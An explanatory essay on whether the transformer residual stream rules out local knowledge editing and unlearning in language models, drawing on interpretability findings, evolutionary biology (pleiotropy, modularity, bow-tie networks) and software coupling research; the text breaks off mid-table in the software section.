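# Does the shared residual stream prevent local editing and unlearning in language models?

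## The residual stream and the case against local changes

Nearly all current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given some text, a transformer computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Developers sometimes want to correct one outdated fact, or remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, without changing anything else. Such attempts tend to go wrong because changing one fact disturbs others, or because knowledge that seemed gone was still in the model or comes back after a little more training.

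One explanation is that the parts of a transformer communicate through a single running vector, the residual stream, so perhaps nothing in the model can be changed in isolation. Judging this explanation requires knowing what the stream does, and the arithmetic is fairly simple.

### Reading from the stream and adding to it

The model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, often several dozen, each with two parts. The attention part consists of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part consists of thousands of neurons and processes each token position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, describes a rough division of labour in which attention moves and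 combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. Many methods for editing facts therefore change MLP weights.

Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on. Write h(0) for the embedding at one token position, and a(k) and m(k) for the attention and MLP outputs of block k at that position. After the last of L blocks the vector is

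h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

The model rescales this final vector, multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

The sum can be split further, because each head adds its own vector and each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector scaled by the neuron's activation. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses heads and single neurons as its basic units, and "component" here covers these as well as whole MLP blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, 1,024 heads and about 459,000 neurons add to a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

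The equation is exact, but its terms are not independent. The output m(5) depends on everything that the earlier components added, so deleting a(2) removes one term from the sum and also changes the later terms.

The stream picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Their experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, covered only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, though the algebra applies to larger ones. A component "reads" by applying a linear map to the stream. For example, a neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own input vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A component "writes" by adding a vector back to the stream. The product of an early component's output weights and a later component's input weights measures how strongly the later component picks up what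 the earlier one wrote, even with many blocks between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Changing one component's output weights changes its virtual weights to every later component.

Elhage and colleagues also observe that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. A component can only add to the stream, so to delete something it has to add the negative. The researchers saw hints that some components do this. Certain neurons have output vectors that point almost opposite to their input vectors, so they subtract roughly what they detect. The researchers cautioned that such neurons might delete information only under some conditions.

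### What normalization does to old content

One step complicates the clean sum. As Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe the standard design, a modern transformer normalizes the stream before each component reads it, and once more before the final readout. In the simplest form, normalizing means dividing the vector by its length. (The variants in use also multiply by constants, and some subtract the mean first.)

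For example, a three-dimensional stream holding (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so a component that reads it receives the normalized vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). A neuron whose input vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) gets a dot product of 1. If another component adds (0, 0, 12), the stream becomes (3, 4, 12), which has length 13 and normalizes to roughly (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The same neuron now gets 5/13, or about 0.38. Its dot product has fallen by more than half, although no component changed the first two coordinates of the stream. If a later component adds (0, 0, −12), the dot product returns to 1.

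Because of normalization, even a write at right angles to everything else in the stream has some effect on every later component that reads the stream. This coupling comes with the shared stream, but it is usually weak for small edits. If an edit adds a vector at right angles to the stream with a tenth of the stream's length, the total length grows by about 0.5 percent. If the vector has a hundredth of the stream's length, the total grows by about 0.005 percent. Normalization can matter a great deal when someone removes a whole layer, but it is unlikely to explain why an edit about one city would damage what the model says about another.

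### Superposition and the dispute over neurons

Interpretability researchers call a model's internal representation of a concept a feature. A feature is commonly a direction in the residual stream, and the further the stream's vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If all features were at right angles to each other, a component could write one without changing what other components read from the rest, ignoring normalization. But a space of d dimensions has only d such directions. Storing more than d features, along directions that overlap, is called superposition.

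Three features can fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is then −1/2, so writing the first at strength 1 also adds −1/2 to the reading of each of the others. Overlaps can be much smaller in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, and vastly more than 4,096 directions can fit with overlaps this small. But the overlaps add up when many features are active together. A hundred active features at strength 1 produce noise of about 10/64, or 0.16, in the reading of any one feature.

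The residual stream is crowded. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, as do those that have yet to read from it. But sharing the stream does not force any particular pair of features to overlap. A single attention head often works in a space of 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 analysis of two language models, shows that the models write features into small subspaces that later layers read, which amount to private channels within the stream.

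Whether individual neurons also mix concepts is a separate question. It bears directly on editing because an editor changes weights, and weights belong to components such as neurons. For some years, most researchers thought that neurons do mix concepts. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and intervening on it affects the model's behaviour on both. They write that individual neurons are often polysemantic. The belief that neurons mix concepts led much of the field to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activity as a longer list of features, each meant to represent one concept.

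Two works challenged that belief in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped build the earlier case for superposition in image models. The essay withdraws that case and attributes the messiness of those models to architectural flaws and weak tools. For language models, it presents estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 percent of these have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these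 figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one function.

In the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more guarded and concede that some neurons really are polysemantic. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9 percent.

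In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires, rather than what makes it fire. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons mostly represent concepts related to that fact.

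At the end of November, inneratom-ai (2026) replied to Goodfire's two pieces with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which applied Goodfire's 2.9 percent allowance to 23 open models and counted the neurons each has to keep per token. Within a family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number of neurons rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The absolute number may be more discouraging for anyone hoping to make a local change, because it shows how many neurons a single prediction depends on. The counts do not test whether a neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately.

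The two sides are partly describing different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained model near its full capacity to have superposition-style compression in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream is where space is short, and that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise. This argument rests more on toy models and plausibility than on measurement, but it fits the evidence above. If it is right, a model can have both clean neurons and a crowded stream.

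Even if every neuron were clean, that would not by itself make facts separable. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Judged by what it writes, the neuron has one function, but silencing it to weaken the hacking fact would also remove the push towards "John" in the Gospel text. Two facts can thus interfere through superposition, where their directions happen to overlap, or without it, when both make proper use of the same part.

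### What editing and unlearning are supposed to achieve

Knowledge editing changes a trained model's weights to alter one or a few facts. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Rome, "is located in", Italy), and list the usual tests of an edit. The edit should change only the targeted fact (specificity) and only a small set of parameters (locality). The new fact should hold when someone rephrases the question, and the model as a whole should work as well as before.

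An edit is local if it changes only a small part of the model, and specific if it changes few answers beyond the intended ones. The objection to local editing is that a local edit may not be specific. ROME, a well-known editing method, changes one matrix in one layer, so its edits are local by construction, but they could still change many other answers.

A specific edit can still change the model's other answers, and these changes are called ripple effects. A successful edit produces all the ripple effects that the new fact implies and no others. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also change its answer to "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" but not its answer about where the Louvre is.

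Unlearning changes a trained model and is meant to remove a body of knowledge, rather than a single fact, while keeping the rest. The developer has a forget set, data whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set, data on which performance should stay the same. The obvious test is whether the model scores low on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set. But a model can pass this test through suppression, where the knowledge stays in the weights but doesn't reach the output. Erasure means that the weights no longer hold the knowledge. The natural comparison is with a model that never saw the forget set. After erasure, the unlearned model should need about as much fine-tuning as that model to acquire the knowledge. If it needs much less, it is relearning, and some of the knowledge had remained in the weights.

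In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models after various methods, the best known being RMU, had supposedly removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from them. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### One objection, three claims

The argument that the residual stream rules out local changes conflates three claims. They involve different causes and lead to different predictions, and one could be true of a model without the others.

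**The overlap claim** is that facts share directions in the stream and weights in the components, so a change meant for one fact also affects others. Shone and Dunlap write that older findings, taken at face value, suggest this problem. If facts are spread over many neurons that each mix several concepts, editing or removing one fact should be hard. Barez and colleagues' definition of polysemanticity describes a small case of this overlap, in which one intervention changes two behaviours. Crowding in the stream could also spread an edit's effects. Virtual weights can link components that never act together on ordinary text because their directions overlap, and an edit could activate such a link.

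If the claim is right, an edit should do the most damage to facts that share many directions or neurons with the edited fact, and should hardly affect facts that share none. Changing one body of knowledge should leave another intact if they occupy separate parts of the model, even though the model still has a shared residual stream. Equal damage to all facts, regardless of overlap, would be evidence against the claim.

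Dot products predict the damage from an edit only approximately, because the layers that read the stream are nonlinear. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained pairs of steering vectors, which are added to the stream to push a model towards some task. Each vector worked for its own task, but their sum steered the model to an unrelated one. Small overlaps can therefore occasionally have large effects that dot products alone would not predict.

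**The persistence claim** is that additive writes and parallel paths let old content survive. The first part of this claim comes from Elhage and colleagues, who observed that information stays in the stream until something deletes it. But that observation applies only within a single run of the model, and knowledge persists between runs in the weights. If one component alone wrote a fact and a developer set its output weights to zero, the stream would not preserve the fact. Additivity would help the edit, because the component's term would drop out of the sum.

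Local changes are harder to make when several components write the same answer to the residual stream in parallel. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths. Barez and colleagues list the hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for a disabled component, among the obstacles to reliable control. The right place to edit is also hard to find. Sun and colleagues warn that a component can appear decisive in a running model because it gathers and amplifies signals from earlier components, while the capability itself lies in those earlier components' parameters.

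If the persistence claim is correct, removing one writer should weaken the answer without eliminating it, and overwriting a fact in a late layer should leave the old answer readable in the stream before that layer. Both effects should occur even for a fact that overlaps with nothing else, and under any training method that leaves several writers in place. Of the three claims, only this one is about additivity itself.

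**The training claim** is that ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping different kinds of knowledge separate. In pretraining, a language model minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The weights affect this loss only through those probabilities, so two models that make identical predictions have identical losses, even if one stores virology in its own set of weights and the other stores it in weights also used for cookery, law and other subjects. Limited capacity may well favour sharing. Cammarata describes watching a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" grow to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". In that account, neurons extend to neighbouring features as they learn, which is efficient but makes those features harder to separate later.

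If the residual stream does not prevent local changes, developers should be able to keep an ordinary stream and make such changes possible through training alone. They could train the model so that data from one domain updates only certain parameters. Deleting those parameters should then remove what the model learned from that data, do little harm elsewhere, and leave nothing that speeds up relearning. If the stream itself were the obstacle, this should fail however carefully they arranged the training.

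Failures in ordinary models rarely show which claim explains them. If unlearned knowledge returns after brief fine-tuning, a parallel path may have survived, or the developer may have kept shared weights because performance on the retain set depended on them. Distinguishing these explanations requires varying how the knowledge is stored while holding the stream fixed, or removing the paths without changing the stored knowledge.

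## Local change in genomes and evolved networks

Biologists have studied a version of this problem for about a century. The genes in a cell share an energy supply and the machinery for making proteins, yet populations have evolved longer legs or different coat colours without serious damage to the rest of the animal. Simulations of evolution are especially useful here because researchers can keep the task fixed and vary the pressures that shape a network.

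### Cross-links between genes and traits

Pleiotropy occurs when one gene affects several traits. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* describes a classic case, phenylketonuria, in which a defect in the gene for a single enzyme leads to intellectual disability, eczema and unusual pigmentation.

Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, asked how a population can improve one trait without spoiling others. They argued that this depends on the genotype-phenotype map, which is how differences in genes translate into differences in traits. They call this map modular if each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function. A mutation can then improve the eye without changing the wing, even though both grow from cells with the same genome.

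Their opening example is a fruit-fly gene called *eyeless*. Other researchers had switched it on in the wrong tissues, and the flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. These eyes had corneas and pigment and responded to light. Switching on the gene changed where an eye grew but not how its parts were arranged.

Wagner and Altenberg also draw on computing. In 1959 Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by randomly changing their code, but the mutations effectively randomized what the programs did. In 1992 Koza evolved working programs by exchanging whole branches of their syntax trees. Both relied on random variation and selection, but they encoded the programs differently, so a single random change could do different things.

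Selection cannot directly favour a modular map from genes to traits, because modularity is a property of how organisms vary, not of any individual organism. Two animals with identical traits do equally well, however entangled the genes behind those traits are. The same reasoning underlies the training claim, which concerns a loss that depends only on a model's predictions.

Wagner and Altenberg doubt that modules arise from selection that keeps every trait as it is, since this favours weakening the effects of all mutations alike. A more likely cause is selection that pushes one trait in a new direction while holding the others in place, which favours losing only the links between that trait and the others. But this works slowly. In a simulation with 100 genes and a population of 200, the selected trait's capacity to vary was still rising after thousands of generations. By then, the trait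 had moved by about 14 standard deviations.

### The cost of complexity

Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, proposed a geometric model in 1930 that shows how harmful cross-links could be. *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) works through this model and an extension that H. Allen Orr published in 2000. Fisher's model treats an organism as a point z in a space with one dimension for each of n traits. The optimum is at the origin, so the organism's distance from it is ‖z‖. A mutation moves the point a distance r in a random direction. A random direction almost always has some component along every axis, so every mutation changes every trait. Biologists call this assumption universal pleiotropy.

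If θ is the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum, the mutation brings the organism closer by roughly

r cos θ − r²/(2‖z‖)

Here r cos θ is the progress along the line, and r²/(2‖z‖) is the penalty for moving sideways. In a space with many dimensions, most random directions are nearly at right angles to any given line, and cos θ typically has a size of about 1/√n. The possible progress therefore shrinks as n grows, while the penalty stays the same. The probability that a mutation helps is about

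P = 1 − Φ(x), with x = r√n/(2‖z‖)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For mutations a fifth as long as the distance to the optimum, P is 31 percent with 25 traits, 16 percent with 100 and about 2 percent with 400.

Orr accounted for the need for a helpful mutation to spread through the population. Its chance of spreading is about twice its fitness advantage, so mutations that help only a little usually die out. Adding traits makes helpful mutations rarer and their benefits smaller. In Orr's formula, going from 25 traits to 100 only halves P but slows adaptation about elevenfold for the mutations in the example above.

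The strongest version of the residual-stream objection assumes something close to universal pleiotropy, in which any change affects everything because everything shares one vector. Normalization does affect everything, but only slightly. If mutations usually had large effects on every trait, complex organisms would adapt very slowly. Wagner and Altenberg conclude that pleiotropy cannot be wholly universal and that many mutations must have limited effects.

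### How many traits a gene affects

Biologists can test this by disabling genes one at a time and counting the traits that change, much as researchers ablate components of a model. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, a review, reports two large surveys. One recorded 253 morphological traits in 2,449 strains of yeast, each with a mutation in a different gene. The median gene affected 7 traits, but the mean was 21.6 because a minority of genes affected a great many. The other survey covered 4,905 genes and 308 traits in mice and found a median of 8 traits per gene and a mean of 8.2. In both species, the median gene affected just under 3 percent of the traits. Jones, in *on the origin of complexity*, describes an analysis of yeast, nematode worms and mice that reached a similar result and also found that genes that affect more traits tend to have stronger effects on each.

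Mackay's work on fruit flies, which the same review summarizes, suggests the opposite. Mackay screened mutations made by inserting a piece of DNA. Of these, 41 percent changed resistance to starvation, 37 percent changed how flies moved when startled and 35 percent changed aggression. The review lists seven traits in all. If the same insertions were tested for all seven, each insertion changed nearly two of them on average, or about 27 percent. According to the review, the yeast and mouse surveys may have missed many real effects because they set high thresholds to avoid false positives.

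The omnigenic model, which Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed in 2017, concerns complex traits such as height or the risk of a common disease. It proposes that gene networks are so interconnected that nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue has a small effect on such a trait, and that these small effects together account for most of the inherited differences between people, much more than the genes with a direct role do. Unlike the knockout surveys, the model does not directly address how many traits each gene affects. But if most genes influence each of many traits, most genes must be at least weakly pleiotropic.

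The findings are compatible if a typical gene has sizeable effects on a few traits and tiny effects on many others, which is probably the best reading of the evidence. Something similar may hold for language models. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Whether a change counts as local depends partly on how large a side effect one is willing to ignore.

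Counting affected traits also treats all side effects alike. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* separates vertical pleiotropy, in which traits change together because they are inherently related, from horizontal pleiotropy, in which a genetic change links otherwise independent traits. The study measured thousands of pairs of traits across hundreds of thousands of yeast cells and found ample evidence of both. Ripple effects in an edited model resemble vertical pleiotropy when the new fact implies them. Unwanted ripple effects resemble horizontal pleiotropy, and only these count against local editing.

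### Selection pressures that produce modules

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that networks can evolve fewer cross-links when their goals change but share the same subgoals. They simulated the evolution of logic circuits and small neural networks. In one task, a network received eight pixels and had to detect certain patterns in the left and right halves. When the goal stayed fixed, evolution produced tangled networks. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between "a pattern on both sides" and "a pattern on at least one side". Both goals require the network to detect the left and right patterns, and they differ only in how the network combines the results. Under these modularly varying goals, the networks evolved a separate module for each subgoal, and evolution could quickly rewire the modules after a switch. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution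 of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses a model simple enough to solve with equations to explain why such goals also speed up evolution.

Varying the goal does not always make networks more modular. In the host-parasite model of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target alternated over time, but no combination of parameters increased modularity. Alternating only half of the target did not increase it either.

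Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a selection pressure that can produce modularity even when the goal stays fixed. Biological connections take material and energy to build and run, so perhaps organisms became modular because modular networks need less wiring. The experiment used the retina task, with the goal of finding a pattern on both sides, and ran 50 trials of 25,000 generations in each of two conditions. The first condition selected networks only for their share of correct answers across all 256 possible inputs. The second also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This cost influenced selection only a quarter of the time, so that performance mattered more.

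They measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. To measure adaptability, they took networks that had reached perfect performance on one goal, switched them to the other, and counted the generations they needed to perform perfectly again. Networks evolved with a connection cost remained subject to it after the switch.

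| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "at least one side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "at least one side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

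Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at every combination of cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, including non-modular ones, so selection for performance alone did not favor modular networks. Yet the networks that evolved under a connection cost adapted about 20 times faster. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that connection costs also lead to a hierarchy of modules, which improves adaptability even after controlling for modularity.

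Real gene networks are sparse. In *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, De Domenico (2025) reports that yeast has nearly 6,000 genes and about 170,000 pairwise interactions, or about 1 percent of the possible pairs. De Domenico argues that the energy needed to build, repair and maintain connections favours sparse, modular networks. By contrast, a standard MLP neuron has a weight for every dimension of the residual stream.

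Whether evolved networks become modular also depends on the form of the mutations. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. Suppose the only requirement is that two strengths sum to 1. With additive mutations, populations spread along the whole line of solutions, including points such as (0.3, 0.7). With multiplicative mutations, they gather near (1, 0) and (0, 1), because multiplying a strength close to zero barely changes it. When the goal consisted of independent parts, multiplicative mutations produced modular networks and additive ones generally did not. Friedlander and colleagues consider multiplication the better model of biological mutations.

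### Bow-ties and shared channels

Modules can still share parts. *Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2015) describes bow-tie networks, in which many inputs pass through a small core and fan out to many outputs. For example, a cell breaks down a wide range of nutrients into 12 precursor molecules and builds its proteins, carbohydrates and nucleic acids from them. The power grid is also a bow-tie, since coal plants and solar panels both supply alternating current at a standard voltage and frequency, and all kinds of appliances run on it.

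This arrangement makes the outer parts easier to change. A microbe that gains an enzyme for a new sugar only has to convert the sugar into something that leads to one of the precursors, and the processes that use the precursors can stay the same. The core is hard to change because replacing a precursor would affect every process that uses it. Similarly, according to *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, highly pleiotropic genes have more protein interactions and are under greater selective constraint, which means that natural selection removes more of the mutations in them.

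But evolution can change where and when an organism uses a core component. Friedlander and colleagues note that in many developing animals, a single "selector" gene combines signals from many other genes and switches on a programme of growth. Altering the activity of such a gene can produce a markedly different body, so biologists suspect that new forms often arise through changes to these genes.

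Friedlander and colleagues also simulated how bow-ties arise. Their main model represents the evolutionary goal as a matrix that turns inputs into outputs. The matrix's rank is its number of independent rows. If every row of a three-by-three matrix is a multiple of the first, its rank is 1, and a single intermediate node can carry all the information needed to compute the outputs. Bow-ties evolved reliably when mutations were multiplicative and the rank was lower than the number of inputs and outputs, and the core narrowed to exactly the rank. No bow-tie could form if all the rows were independent.

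The residual stream resembles a bow-tie's core in that hundreds of thousands of neurons can read from and write to a few thousand dimensions. Changing what a direction in the stream represents would require changing every component that uses it. Changing one component is much easier, provided that it still writes something the others can use. Similarly, a utility can replace a coal plant with solar panels without affecting any appliance, but a power station that pushed the grid's frequency off its standard value would disturb all of them. A shared channel therefore allows local changes, although the effects of an incompatible change can spread through it.

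The comparison is limited because a metabolic core works by discarding differences between its inputs. Once a cell has turned two sugars into the same precursor, it no longer matters which sugar the molecule came from. A language model has to keep Paris and Rome distinct all the way to the output, so it cannot compress its knowledge in the same way. This is why the residual stream is crowded and why facts may overlap there.

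### Mutation, gradient descent and deliberate edits

Language models learn by gradient descent, which differs from evolution in several ways that matter here. Erden and Faltings see close parallels between machine learning and an older view of evolution. Their *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) gives the standard rule, in which every weight moves at each step in the direction that reduces the average error over the examples. A neuron that is useful for recipes can therefore change in response to a text about viruses. Their *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) says that a new gradient affects the entire network. This is slightly too strong, since a silent neuron's weights receive little or no gradient, but nothing in the rule confines a change to one module.

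Gradient updates are also additive, like the mutations that generally failed to produce modules in the simulations of Friedlander and colleagues, although those mutations were random and gradient steps are not. Standard training has no connection cost either. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but it penalizes large weights rather than the number of connections. For example, if two weights must sum to 1, their sum of squares is smallest at (0.5, 0.5), which keeps both connections, rather than at (1, 0), which removes one.

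These differences suggest that ordinary training should produce more tangled networks than evolution does. But this is only an expectation, and the 2026 studies of neurons found that language models were less tangled than many researchers had assumed.

Erden and Faltings also describe a well-known failure of neural networks. A network that learns several tasks one after another loses the earlier ones, but it retains them if it learns all the tasks together or keeps rehearsing old examples. So the network has room for all the tasks, and it loses the earlier ones because training on a new task no longer rewards performance on them.

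A person editing a model has an advantage over evolution because they can choose the direction of a change, while mutations have random directions. In Fisher's model, the cost of complexity comes from this randomness. A change of length r aimed straight at the optimum has cos θ = 1 and brings the organism closer by the full r, however many traits there are. An editor can likewise calculate which weights affect an answer and choose a combination of changes whose side effects largely cancel. The cost of complexity is therefore a poor argument against editing, unless the model's weights allow no such combination.

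Evolution can tolerate far more failures than model editing can. In Wagner and Altenberg's account, a variant needs only a small chance of being an improvement, because selection discards the rest. A developer who corrects a fact in a model that millions of people use needs nearly every edit to work.

Despite these differences, biology considerably strengthens the case for the training claim. Clune and colleagues changed only what selection rewarded, keeping the task and the type of network the same, and the networks became much easier to adapt. The evidence also fits the overlap claim, because the side effects of a mutation vary greatly from gene to gene even though all genes share a cell. If a shared medium were enough to make changes global, the typical yeast or mouse gene would have affected far more than 3 percent of the traits.

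Biology provides less evidence about the persistence claim. Genomes can hold hidden content. Wagner and Altenberg note that mutants often vary more than normal organisms, partly because the mutation exposes genetic differences that the normal genome suppresses. Erden and Faltings add that evolution can switch off an ancestral trait without dismantling the genes behind it, so the trait may later return quickly. This closely resembles suppression and relearning in a language model, but it is not evidence that additivity makes knowledge hard to remove. The trait persists because of how genes regulate each other, and that regulation has no counterpart to components that add their outputs to a running sum.

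## Shared data and the spread of changes in software

Programmers can choose how the parts of a system communicate, and since the 1970s they have studied which choices keep a change in one part from spreading to others. Some of the systems they built share data in ways that resemble the residual stream.

### Two designs for one program

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small program that builds an index. The program reads lines of text and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. For example, "evolution of eyes" also gives "of eyes evolution" and "eyes evolution of". It then lists all the shifts alphabetically, so a reader can look up a line by any of its words.

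The flowchart design has one module for each step (reading, shifting, sorting and printing) and a fifth that runs the others in order. The modules work directly on shared tables in memory. The alternative design adds a module for storing lines, and only that module's code depends on how memory is laid out. Other modules get a character by calling CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r.

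Parnas listed five decisions that programmers might well revise later, and worked out which modules they would have to rewrite.

| Decision to revise | Modules affected in the flowchart design | Modules affected in the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters into each machine word | All 5 | 1 |
| Storing an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | 3 | 1 |
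| Sorting the whole list in advance | At least 2 | 1 |

The alternative design follows a principle that Parnas called information hiding. Each module contains a design decision that may change, and its interface, the set of functions that other modules can call, reveals as little as possible about that decision. Almost everything the program does involves the lines of text, so the modules still share them, but no code outside the storage module can depend on their layout.

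An interface can also reveal too much. Parnas's shifting module guaranteed a particular order for the shifts, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted. Parnas called this a design error.

### Coupling through shared data

Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, defined coupling as the strength of the association that a connection creates between two modules. Coupling depends on how complicated the connection is, whether it refers to a whole module or to something inside one, and what passes through it. Modules that only exchange data are the least coupled. Coupling is stronger if one module passes a switch that controls what another does, and stronger still if one module modifies another's code.

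Common coupling occurs when modules share global data, which any of them can read or set directly. Stevens and colleagues point out that a shared data area couples every module that uses it to every other, even if their functions are unrelated. In one of their examples, only two modules use the variable X, but changing its length means recompiling every module that uses the shared area, because the format of the data has changed.

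In another example, one module reads a line from a terminal, using an address stored in a variable that belongs to the module that fetches commands. A programmer then adds a third module, which changes the address so that it can read data from a different terminal. The next command now comes from the wrong terminal. The variable's format is unchanged, but two modules are setting it for incompatible purposes, so the problem is ownership. Stevens and colleagues recommend passing the address directly to the reading module in each call.

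They also count the paths along which changes and errors can spread. If M modules share N variables, there are

N × M × (M − 1)

paths, because each variable links every module to every other in both directions. Three modules that share 25 variables have 150 paths. Dividing the shared area into smaller ones reduces the number. For example, if all three modules need only 5 of the variables, and just two modules need each of the other 20, the total falls to 5 × 6 + 20 × 2 = 70. The formula counts every possible path, including ones that never cause trouble in practice.

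### Global variables in Linux

The kernel of an operating system manages memory, hardware and running programs. *Maintainability of the Linux kernel* examined 365 versions of Linux and counted the instances of common coupling between each of 17 kernel modules and all other modules. Two modules share common coupling if both refer to the same global variable, as defined in a technical report on the work, *Maintainability of Linux Kernel* (2001). The number of instances grew exponentially with the version number, while the code in each kernel module grew only linearly. The researchers warned that Linux would eventually become exceedingly hard to maintain unless developers restructured it to minimize common coupling. Thomas (2008), in *An Analysis of Software Quality and Maintainability Metrics*, looked at 83 stable versions and also found that both the kernel and its common coupling grew.

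Developers still maintain and extend Linux in 2026, so common coupling has not been as crippling as the warning might suggest. Counting shared variables shows where a change could cause trouble, but not how often it does.

Some shared variables are also more dangerous than others. *Categorization of common coupling* (Yu, Schach and colleagues, 2004) sorts them by which modules set and read them: kernel modules or optional modules outside the kernel. If outside code can set a variable that the kernel reads, a mistake in that code can affect the kernel. Outside code can read a variable that only the kernel sets without putting the kernel at risk.

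*Fine-Grain Analysis of Common Coupling*, by Feitelson, Adeshiyan and colleagues, considers large data structures with many fields. Two modules that use different fields of the same structure are coupled if the structure counts as one variable, but not if each field counts separately. The residual stream poses the same problem, because all components share it but may use different directions in it.

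### Calculating propagation cost

A change can also spread indirectly, from one module to a second and on to a third. Propagation cost measures the share of a program that changes could reach in this way. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) used it, along with other measures, to compare Linux with Mozilla, the browser that later gave rise to Firefox. The calculation starts with a matrix of direct dependencies between source files.

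Suppose a program has four modules, A, B, C and D. A depends on B, and both B and D depend on C. In the matrix below, a 1 means that the row's module depends directly on the column's module.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
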